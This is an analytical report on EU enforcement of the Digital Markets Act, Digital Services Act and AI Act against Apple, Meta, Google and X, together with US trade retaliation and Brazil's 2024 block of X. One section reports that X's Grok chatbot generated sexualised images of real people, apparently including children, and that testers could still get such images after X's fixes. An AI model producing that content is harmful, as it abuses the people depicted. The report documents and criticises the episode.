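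A designation covers particular services, so the Act applies to the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Companies can contest a designation, and in June 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that Facebook Marketplace should not come under the Act, according to The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026). The Commission had already dropped Marketplace in April 2025 because too few businesses used it, so the ruling had little practical effect.

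Gatekeepers have six months to comply. They must let users install rival app stores, let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and give rivals' products the same access to a phone's functions as their own products get. They may not rank their own services above competitors' or combine people's data across services without consent.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens an investigation, sends the company preliminary findings and considers its reply. It can then order the company to stop and fine it. If the breach continues, the Commission can add periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day. It opened its cases against Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined both in April 2025, whereas Meta was fined over its data transfers only after a ten-year dispute.

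The Commission can also spell out how a gatekeeper must meet an obligation. These "specification" decisions are binding but carry no fine, because they do not assess whether the company has broken the law, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains. A company that ignored one would risk an ordinary investigation.

### USB-C everywhere, rival app stores only in Europe

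In 2022 the EU adopted a separate law requiring new phones, tablets and cameras to charge through a USB-C port from 28 December 2024. Apple had opposed the idea, arguing that it would hold back innovation and turn existing cables into waste. But in September 2023, 15 months before the deadline, it launched the iPhone 15, which had a USB-C port in every country.

In January 2024, Apple responded to the Digital Markets Act by announcing that it would allow rival app stores and payment systems on iPhones, but only in the EU. Apple's software checks the country of the user's account and the phone's location, so someone in New York cannot simply install a rival store.

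The two cases fit the claim that how widely a company applies a rule depends on the cost of selling different versions of a product in different regions. Selling iPhones with a different port outside Europe would have required a second design and separate stock, while limiting alternative app stores to Europe required some code and a new set of contracts.

Applying the EU's App Store rules worldwide would have cost Apple more than applying its USB-C rule worldwide. Adopting USB-C meant giving up some licence fees from makers of Lightning accessories, and many customers already used USB-C with their Macs and iPads. App Store commissions are worth far more than those fees. In February 2024 Luca Maestri, then Apple's chief financial officer, told investors that the EU accounted for about 7% of App Store revenue worldwide. Offering the European terms everywhere would have put the other 93% at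 risk.

Apple also varies its hardware by market when it chooses to. iPhones sold in the United States have had no SIM card slot since 2022, while most sold in mainland China take two cards. When the charger law took effect, Apple stopped selling the iPhone 14 and iPhone SE in the EU because they had Lightning ports. It kept selling them elsewhere until February 2025, which cost little because it had already designed them.

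A better test is to compare changes that Apple could easily limit to Europe. On the day Apple announced the EU-only app stores, it also allowed game-streaming apps worldwide. Later in 2024 it opened the iPhone's contactless payment chip to competitors. Competitors could use it for free in Europe, where Apple had made a commitment to settle a competition case, and for a fee in the United States and several other countries. Apple extended the changes that cost it little or that it could charge for, and kept the expensive one, the app stores, in Europe.

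The cost of splitting therefore determines whether a company has a real choice, and its decision then depends largely on the revenue at stake outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung's formula includes both factors, so these cases support it better than they support the simpler claim.

Rival app stores became available on iPhones in Japan in December 2025, after Japan passed a law similar to the Digital Markets Act. Apple did not match its European terms there, because only users in the EU can install apps directly from a developer's website (Apple, 2026).

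### Apple's fine and its new terms

The new app stores attracted few large developers at first, partly because of Apple's fees. Developers who wanted to use them had to accept a "Core Technology Fee" of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. A free app with 10 million such installations and a little advertising income would have owed €4.5 million a year.

The €500 million fine of April 2025 was for Apple's restrictions on how developers could tell users about cheaper offers outside the App Store. Apple relaxed these restrictions that June but introduced new charges at the same time. *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, observes that each of Apple's adjustments came with terms that helped it keep its market position.

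Apple lost a court challenge over the EU's app store rules on 8 July 2026, according to Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026). On 18 August it announced a single set of terms for all developers in the EU, which took effect on 1 October. Apple now charges a percentage of digital sales:

| How the customer buys | Standard commission | Reduced commission |
|---|---|---|
| In an App Store app, through Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
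| In an App Store app, through another payment system | 20% | 10% |
| On a website, through a link in an App Store app | 15% | 10% |
| In an app from a rival store or the developer's website | 5% | No reduced rate |

The reduced rates cover small businesses and members of some other Apple programmes. Apple also abolished the Core Technology Fee and made it easier for companies to qualify to run an app store.

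The end of the fee matters most to free apps with many users. Paulo Trezentos, who runs the rival app store Aptoide, told Xinhua that the change could make competition fairer between developers with different business models. Developers have a good reason to sell through their own websites, since a link costs them 11 percentage points less than Apple's payment system. Using another payment system inside the app saves only six points, and the payment company will take some of that.

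The Commission welcomed the terms and said it would monitor them. Lovejoy (2026) writes in *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* that the dispute appears to be over. Apple said the changes resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. It did not mention the €500 million fine, which it had appealed against in July 2025.

Apple is unlikely to have changed its position because of the fine alone, which was only about 0.14% of its annual revenue. The threat of periodic penalties was more serious, since at the maximum rate they would have cost Apple about $54 million a day and exceeded the fine within eleven days. Still, Apple took almost two and a half years after the compliance deadline to reach terms the Commission welcomed, and it collected higher commissions in the meantime.

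### Meta's choice between tracking and payment

Meta's case concerned personalised adverts, which are central to its business. The company has to ask users for consent before combining their data from different services for advertising. Users who refuse are entitled to an equivalent service that uses less of their data.

In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between accepting full tracking and paying a monthly subscription, initially €9.99 on the web, for a version without adverts. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the Commission found that this neither offered the less personalised service the Act requires nor let people consent freely. It fined Meta €200 million.

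Meta had already changed the system in November 2024, when it cut the subscription price and added a free version with "less personalised ads", which interrupted users with advertising breaks. The Commission did not immediately rule on this version. Meta made minor changes in June 2025 under the threat of periodic penalties, and in December it promised a clearer choice between full and limited personalisation. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first such choice on Meta's social networks.

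Meta introduced the new screens in January 2026. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, concluded in *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) that they still broke the law. The first screen asks whether the user wants to pay for a service without adverts. Only people who say no then choose how much personalisation they want, so someone could pay without learning about the free alternative. BEUC also objects that Meta describes full tracking more favourably and probably preselects it for most people.

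BEUC's best argument is that the advertising breaks make Meta's private option worse to use, although the Act requires an equivalent service. Having less data may make Meta's adverts less relevant, but it does not explain why Meta has to interrupt people. BEUC did credit Meta with removing a misleading screen that told users they were "all set" before they had reached the choice about personalisation.

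BEUC's claim that the design steers people towards tracking is plausible, but its analysis is based on the screens and has no figures on what users chose. The Commission said it would seek evidence on the uptake and effects of the new system, which could help settle the question. No decision on the January 2026 version was publicly known by early December. Meta therefore still offers the system that BEUC considers unlawful, and the Commission can still return to the case.

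Meta has a strong reason to give up as little as possible. In 2025 it told investors that 16% of its 2024 revenue, or about $26 billion, came from the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland. A 1% fall in that revenue would cost Meta more in a year than the fine.

Meta did not extend the less personalised version to Britain. In September 2025 it announced that British users could pay to avoid adverts or continue with personalised ones, a choice similar to the one the Commission had ruled unlawful five months earlier.

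### Features that arrived late or not at all

Apple and Google have also launched some features in Europe months after other markets, or withheld them:

| Feature | First launch elsewhere | The company's reason for the delay | EU release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | May 2024 | European regulation in general | March 2025, in eight EU countries |
| Apple Intelligence (writing tools and other AI features) on iPhone and iPad | October 2024 | Opening the features to rivals could endanger privacy and security | March 2025 |
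| iPhone Mirroring (using an iPhone from a Mac) | September 2024 | No secure way to offer it on other companies' devices | Still withheld in September 2025 |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | More engineering needed to open it to rivals without exposing conversations | December 2025 |
| Visited places and preferred routes in Apple Maps | September 2025 | Other developers could get access to users' locations | Still withheld in September 2025 |
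| Siri AI (a rebuilt voice assistant) on iPhone and iPad | Autumn 2026 | Regulators rejected its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely | No date announced |

The Commission usually answers that the Act does not stop anyone from launching a product. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, treated Apple's 2024 announcement as an admission that its AI features would restrict competition. Věra Jourová, another commissioner at the time, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Europeans might get new technology up to half a year later because the EU wanted to be sure the technology benefited people.

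Siri AI is the most important of these features, and the dispute over it is the least settled. Apple announced the delay on 8 June 2026, the day it unveiled the assistant. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it had spent months proposing ways to launch while safely supporting other assistants. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) reports that one proposal involved a "Trusted System Agent" and another an 18-month rollout.

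Apple did offer Siri AI to Europeans on the Mac and its Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Act does not cover. In 2024 it had similarly released Apple Intelligence on European Macs months before European iPhones. This is good evidence that the Act caused the delays, since an unfinished product or a shortage of European languages should have affected every device.

It is harder to say whether Apple had no choice. It launched Live Translation in the EU three months after saying the feature needed more work, and Apple Intelligence also arrived without any change in the law. Both episodes are consistent with a real engineering problem that took a few months to solve, but they also make Apple's warnings about the Act look exaggerated. But Apple could also lose sales by withholding Siri AI, because Europeans can instead buy an Android phone with Google's Gemini assistant built in.

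MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) points out that Google launched Gemini on Android without first reaching an agreement with the Commission. The Act therefore did not prevent the launch of a deeply integrated assistant, but it created a risk that Google would later have to share the same functions with competitors, perhaps on a timetable it disliked.

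### Apple's call for repeal

On 24 September 2025 Apple published a statement on the Act's effects on EU users and called for the law to be repealed or, failing that, substantially changed. It argued that the law delayed new features and exposed people to scams and harmful apps. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had no intention of repealing the Act.

Apple made the call while the European Commission was consulting the public for its first review of the law. The resulting *DMA Review*, published in April 2026, proposed no revision. The Commission credited the Act with new app stores on Apple's devices, more users for small browsers and about 40 outside developers building tools with data that people had transferred from gatekeepers. It acknowledged that some services had become less seamless, but expected the inconvenience to fade as people got used to more choice.

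The Commission was assessing a law that it enforces and has often defended, so its favourable verdict is not surprising. Its examples show that businesses have used the new openings, but not how much most Europeans benefit or whether the benefits outweigh the loss of features. Apple's list covers what users lost but leaves out what they gained from lower prices or more choice.

By late 2026, withholding features in the EU had not won Apple a change in the Digital Markets Act, but it had made the company's complaints about the law concrete and easy for any iPhone owner to understand.

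### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In the WhatsApp case, the Commission feared that Meta would shut rivals out of an AI market before an ordinary investigation could finish. Companies such as OpenAI had offered their chatbots through WhatsApp's service for businesses. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose chatbots starting on 15 January 2026, while its own assistant, Meta AI, remained in the app. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

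Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which is separate from the Garante, acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 how Meta built its assistant into WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the case continued. Meta exempted phone numbers with Italy's country code from the ban and blocked the chatbots in other EU countries.

The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. Meta then offered to let competitors back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said the fee was too high for them to sustain, without giving details. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

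Meta had five working days to comply with the Commission's emergency order to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free, or risk a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. The Commission had last used this kind of order in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). It issued the order to Meta under ordinary competition law, although WhatsApp is also a designated service under the Digital Markets Act.

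Meta said it would appeal and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The complaint has some merit, since OpenAI can afford to pay and serving millions of conversations costs money. But Meta AI reaches the same users without paying another company for access, so even a moderate fee could put its rivals at a disadvantage.

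The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that competitors did not need WhatsApp and that the technical burden justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument has more support than the second because people can easily use ChatGPT through its own app, but a new company without a well-known app may depend much more on reaching people in the messaging apps they already use. The second is difficult for outsiders to judge without data on how much traffic the chatbots created.

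### Opening Android to other assistants

The Commission has also begun to apply the Digital Markets Act to AI assistants. On 16 July 2026 it issued two specification decisions to Google. One covers Android phones, which about 60% of EU mobile users have, and the other covers Google Search data.

On Android, Gemini can respond to a spoken command, see what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. Google had reserved many of these functions for its own services. It must now open 11 features to competitors free of charge, including on other manufacturers' phones. A user could then wake a rival assistant by voice and ask it to order groceries in the background. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for most of these changes and gives Google another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

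An assistant that reads messages and operates other apps could do serious damage if malicious or badly secured. Google may therefore require competitors to meet privacy and security standards for five of the most sensitive features. Google and independent bodies will certify competitors, and must decide on each request within four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that certification gives Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. This is a real risk, since Google will help decide which of its competitors get access, but the Commission limited it by requiring objective conditions and banning additional commercial ones. The first applications, from May 2027, should show whether the system works.

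Google could also comply by removing the features from Gemini. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), written before the final decision, calls this the easiest way to give every assistant equal access. Google has removed features in Europe before, including some links between Search and Google Maps in 2024, to avoid favouring its own service. But withdrawing Gemini's main functions from most European phones would be a much bigger loss for Google and would help competitors that have their own apps.

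Google's experience so far suggests that launching first and hoping for approval can work in the EU, although Daring Fireball concludes that it is a poor strategy. Google has not been fined over Gemini's place in Android, and it can keep most of its advantage until August 2027. Apple avoided an order like Google's by withholding Siri AI, but its European customers don't have Siri AI on their phones.

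Under the second decision, Google must start sharing anonymised search data with competitors in January 2027, at a price set by a formula. AI chatbots that search the web can qualify, so OpenAI could benefit. As in the WhatsApp case, the EU is using its leverage over one American company partly to help others.

The Commission has not yet designated any AI assistant as a gatekeeper's service in its own right. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission's April 2026 review did not add generative AI to the list of core platform services. But the list already includes "virtual assistants", and the Commission said it would assess whether some AI services belong in that category. It could therefore bring a product such as ChatGPT under the Act without a new law, if the product and its owner met the criteria.

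## X, Grok and American retaliation against EU platform rules

Unlike the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act includes a last-resort power to block a platform. In early 2026 some European politicians wanted to use it against X, Elon Musk's social network. X had an advantage that Clearview and DeepSeek lacked, because the American government regards the EU's platform rules as a trade barrier and as censorship.

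### What the largest platforms must do

The Act's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms and search engines. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or public health, and act to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits, publish an archive of their adverts, give researchers access to data and offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling. Each company first assesses its own risks, so disputes with the Commission are often about whether it took a risk seriously enough rather than about particular posts.

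The Commission follows much the same steps to investigate and fine companies under the Digital Services Act as under the Digital Markets Act. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments first. TikTok did this over its advertising archive on the same day the Commission fined X, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

Blocking a service takes much longer. Under the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, the Commission must first have exhausted its other powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm that no other law can prevent. The Commission then invites comments for at least 14 working days and asks the regulator in the company's EU home country to act, which for X is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator must demand a plan from the company's management. If the plan fails and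 the breach involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, the regulator can ask a court to restrict access for four weeks. The court can allow extensions.

No regulator had used this power when Bennett (2026) reviewed it in January in *Why Europe Could Block X Over Grok Scandal But Probably Won’t*, and no use was publicly known by early December. Bennett, who used to work for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, doubts that a court would agree to block X, because millions of people use it lawfully. Internet providers in 27 countries would also have to carry out the block, and some national regulators might not support it.

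Bennett also thinks the Commission's power to order urgent "interim measures" could include blocking. That would be a bold reading, since it would let the Commission skip most of the Act's safeguards on blocking.

### The €120 million fine

The Commission designated X as a very large platform in April 2023 and opened a formal investigation that December into how X handled illegal content and disinformation, and into three narrower transparency issues. It issued preliminary findings on the transparency issues in July 2024 and fined X €120 million over them on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Digital Services Act.

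The first breach concerned the blue checkmark. When X was called Twitter, it gave the mark to well-known accounts after checking who ran them, but X now sells it to anyone. The Commission found this deceptive. It was also concerned that the mark exposed users to scams by impersonators (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Act doesn't require X to verify users, but it prohibits X from falsely implying that it has. The other two breaches were an advertising archive that was hard to search and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data.

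Musk responded by calling for the EU to be abolished. X also closed the Commission's advertising account, which had little effect on the Commission because it had stopped buying adverts on X two years earlier, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X then asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

X began to comply with the decision while fighting it in court. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised a faster and more detailed advertising archive. It also promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to let them collect it automatically, which its terms had forbidden. The plan does not cover the checkmark, because the Act requires such plans only for breaches of duties that apply solely to the largest platforms, and the ban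 on deceptive design also applies to smaller ones.

The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because the provisions for auditing it were weak. The Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months, until January 2027, to carry it out. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *X's plan for remedying EU digital law breaches* that this allowed X to avoid penalty payments in the meantime. It is too early to know how well the plan works.

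It is unclear whether X has paid the fine. A company that appeals can usually provide a bank guarantee instead, and Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* criticises the Commission for not disclosing which option X chose.

### Grok's images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person pictured. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

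Some of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of about 20,000 images. CCDH counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, not all of which would necessarily be illegal everywhere. Even if the true number is much lower, this was a serious failure.

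X changed Grok in stages, and the changes did not all apply in the same places:

| When | What X changed or promised | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | Let only paying subscribers make images by asking Grok on X | Worldwide |
| Mid-January 2026 | Said it would stop Grok on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing | Worldwide, including for paying subscribers |
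| Mid-January 2026 | Said it would block users from generating new images of real people in such clothing | Only where such images are illegal |
| By January 2027 | Improve the advertising archive and researchers' access to data | Required only for the EU |

Euronews' *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026) reported the worldwide editing ban on 15 January, 11 days before the Commission opened its formal inquiry. The Commission had already demanded information from X and ordered it to keep its documents about Grok, so EU pressure may have contributed to the change. But Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations. Because so many governments acted within two weeks, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the EU.

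The third change is easier to explain, because geoblocking a single feature takes little effort. The changes were also incomplete. Reuters journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get it to produce sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people had not consented.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the formal inquiry on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the network, as the Act requires for changes that critically affect risk. It also extended its 2023 investigation of the algorithms that choose what users see. An official said X's changes had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*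 (2026).

Vergnolle makes a strong case that X broke the law. None of the three annual risk reports X had published by then mentioned Grok, and one described the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok belongs to a separate company, xAI, but the Act also covers a platform's "related systems", and Grok was posting its images directly on X.

The Irish Labour Party (2026) urged the Commission to review X quickly and noted that the law allows a temporary suspension. Images of child abuse come much closer to the legal threshold for suspension than a misleading checkmark does, because they involve a crime against a person. But the Commission had not yet issued a decision that X could defy, so it was far from having exhausted its other powers. The Commission said it could order interim measures if X did not make "meaningful adjustments" (Law Society of Ireland,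 *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026), but no such order had been made public by early December.

Vergnolle still treated the inquiry as undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. A separate EU ban on AI tools for making such images took effect that week. Vergnolle reasonably asks whether Europe needs new rules when it has not finished enforcing the existing ones.

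### Tariff threats and visa bans

The United States has its own market access leverage, because European companies want to sell to Americans. In 2024 the EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States. If sales did not fall, an extra tariff of one percentage point would come to about €5 billion a year, more than 40 times the fine on X. Carmakers and other exporters with no connection to social media would bear the cost, and they could press their governments to go easier on American platforms.

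In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. It relied partly on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US trade representative investigate unfair foreign practices and impose tariffs or restrict services in response. In August, the US and the EU published a trade deal that capped most American tariffs on EU goods at 15%. Both promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission insisted that it had not agreed to change its platform laws. Four days later, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital rules that he considered discriminatory.

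The American demands became more specific that autumn. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that lower steel and aluminium tariffs depended on a more "balanced" approach to digital regulation. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera called this blackmail. Eleven days after the fine on X, the US trade representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, naming nine, including Spotify, SAP and Mistral.

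On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner from France who had overseen the creation of the Digital Services Act. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. The Commission condemned the bans and said it would respond quickly if necessary. Ahmed, who lives in the United States, sued and won a temporary court order blocking his detention.

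The American complaint about Breton had some basis. In August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton warned Musk in a letter that the Act applied to harmful content the interview might amplify in the EU. The Commission said Breton had acted without its approval. The complaint applies much less to the fine on X, since none of the three breaches concerned what users may say. The unfinished part of the 2023 investigation, which covers disinformation, comes closer to regulating speech.

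American officials also say that the EU singles out American companies. Peers notes that nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American. These include TikTok, Temu and AliExpress from China and Zalando from Germany. That is a fair answer to the claim that the law applies only to American companies, although some of these companies have several designated services and so have more to comply with.

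In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Section 301 remained available, but it is slower because it requires an investigation first. The administration then tried a more ordinary legal route, and on 24 September the Justice Department said it had applied to support X's case at the General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes Brett Shumate, a department official, who accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and had plenty of evidence.

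### Did the pressure change EU decisions?

The clearest sign that American pressure has affected EU enforcement is a competition case against Google. The Commission had planned to announce a fine over Google's advertising technology on 1 September 2025. Reuters reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected because Washington had not yet lowered its tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion four days after the planned date, so his objection seems to have delayed the fine slightly. There is no good evidence that it reduced the amount.

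The evidence is weaker for X. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission would miss its target of finishing the transparency case before the summer break because it was waiting for the outcome of the trade talks. The Commission answered that its enforcement was independent of trade negotiations. The decision came in December, after the trade deal, which is consistent with the report. But large investigations often run late, and the Commission announced the fine while Lutnick's offer on steel was still open.

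The size of the fine also led to suspicion, because The New York Times had reported in April 2025 that it could exceed $1 billion. X doesn't publish its accounts, but outside estimates put its revenue at about $2.5 billion a year. On that figure, the Act's maximum fine of 6% of turnover would be about $150 million, and the €120 million fine was worth roughly $140 million at the time. A billion-dollar fine would have required the Commission to also count the revenue of Musk's other companies, such as SpaceX, which it had reportedly considered doing.

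The fine was therefore close to the maximum for X alone but tiny relative to Musk's whole business. The Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the aim was to enforce the law, not to impose the highest possible fines. Fear of retaliation could have made the lower figure more attractive, but three transparency breaches would also be a weak legal basis for including SpaceX's revenue in the calculation.

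The visa bans came too late to affect the fine, and they did not stop the Commission from opening the Grok inquiry a month later. They may have had more effect on the people who supply regulators with evidence. The ban on Ahmed did not silence the CCDH, which published its estimate of Grok's images within weeks, but a young researcher who hopes to work in America might choose another subject.

Ten months without a decision on Grok is normal for the Digital Services Act, judging by cases unrelated to Musk, although one might have hoped for more speed in a case about images of children. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached its preliminary findings on scam adverts only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It began investigating TikTok's recommendation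 system in February 2024 and announced its preliminary finding of a breach in November 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

The Commission accepted X's action plan against the advice of national regulators, which looks more like leniency. But it also partly addressed their objections, and no document or official has publicly connected the decision to Washington. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Cook and Chan that the Commission did not expect the X case to affect wider relations with the United States, including the tariff talks.

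American pressure probably delayed some decisions by days or months, and it may have made the Commission more cautious about fines. It did not stop the Commission from acting against American platforms. The true effect could be larger than the public record suggests, because outsiders can't observe the investigations that officials decided not to open.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU designed its Anti-Coercion Instrument for this kind of pressure. The law took effect in December 2023, after China restricted trade with Lithuania over Lithuania's ties with Taiwan. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member country change a particular policy. A threat of tariffs unless the EU weakens the Digital Services Act fits this definition closely. A visa ban fits it less well, because its effect on trade is indirect.

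The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The national governments then decide whether coercion has occurred, by a qualified majority of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. If they decide it has, the EU tries to negotiate. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, which governments can block by a qualified majority. The countermeasures can include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, limits on investment, weaker protection for intellectual property and restrictions on services.

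Services matter most here because the EU buys far more of them from the United States than it sells. In 2024 it had a deficit of about €148 billion in services, but a surplus of about €198 billion in goods. The EU therefore has more to lose than the United States from an exchange of tariffs on goods, but this is reversed for services, so it could restrict American cloud, software or advertising companies instead. Such restrictions would differ from the powers in the GDPR or the Digital Services Act because a company could lose European customers without having broken any rule.

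As of early December 2026, the EU was not publicly known to have used the instrument. In July 2025, when Trump threatened a 30% tariff on EU goods, France wanted the EU to prepare to use it, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that it was for extraordinary situations and that the EU was not yet in one. President Emmanuel Macron raised the idea again in January 2026, after Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU had to decide. Some saw the withdrawal as proof that a credible EU threat works, but financial markets had also fallen sharply and American politicians had objected.

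EU governments have hesitated partly because a trade dispute with the United States would hurt them in different ways. German carmakers and Italian food producers depend on American buyers, while Ireland's public finances depend heavily on tax from American technology and drug companies. European businesses and hospitals also run on American cloud services that they could not replace quickly. The larger worry is defence, since most EU countries rely on the United States through NATO and want it to keep supporting Ukraine. Even a government that expects the EU to win a trade dispute over platform rules might not want to start one.

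This weakens the instrument as a deterrent. Washington can threaten tariffs in an afternoon, but the EU needs months and a broad majority to respond with it, and everyone can see which governments are reluctant.

### Brazil's suspension of X

In August 2024 Brazil cut off access to X, which the EU has never done. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered X to block accounts under investigation for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Musk called the orders illegal censorship, and X refused to obey some of them. X closed its Brazilian office that month, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Moraes gave the company 24 hours to appoint a new one. It did not, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X throughout the country.

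Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to get around the block. A panel of five judges upheld the suspension three days later. The court froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, and took money from X and Starlink to pay X's fines.

X had more than 20 million users in Brazil, and millions of people joined its smaller rival Bluesky within days. In mid-September X briefly became available again after a technical change, which the company called inadvertent, and the court imposed another fine. X then complied by appointing a representative, blocking the accounts and paying 28.6 million reais, a little over $5 million, in fines. Moraes restored access on 8 October, 39 days after the order.

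Brazil's fines were far smaller in total than the EU's, so it is hard to believe that they alone changed Musk's mind. The loss of users to a competitor and the risk to Starlink are a better explanation. Brazil's experience also weakens Bennett's argument that VPNs would make a block largely symbolic. Some Brazilians did use VPNs, but advertisers and most users did not wait for X to return. The threat of a large fine probably discouraged ordinary users from evading the block, but it is hard to imagine a European court approving such a fine.

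Moraes made a few specific demands that X could meet in a week, whereas the Commission wants X to assess and reduce risks, which is harder to define and to check. Moraes could also act almost immediately, and many Brazilians who disliked Musk were still uneasy that one judge could block a whole network. An Irish court would have to wait for the Commission to exhaust its other powers. Such safeguards protect the millions of people who use X lawfully, but they also give X much less reason to fear exclusion from Europe.

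Brazil later faced American retaliation too. In July 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and the court's orders to American social networks. His administration also opened a Section 301 investigation that covered digital trade, revoked Moraes's visa and imposed financial sanctions on him. The court convicted Bolsonaro that September. In November Trump removed the extra tariffs on coffee, beef and other foods, whose prices had become a political problem in the United States. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December.

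## The AI Act's conditions for selling general-purpose models

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X after the company had refused specific orders, but under the AI Act a company's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, even if nobody has complained about the model. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Act that this applies to providers based anywhere, whether they charge for the model or give it away.

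### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A developer can place a model on the market by publishing it for download, selling other companies access to it, or building it into a product such as a chatbot. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can also cover a model a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

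The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, according to the annotated text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A laboratory can therefore probably experiment for months with a model more capable than any it sells before most of the duties apply.

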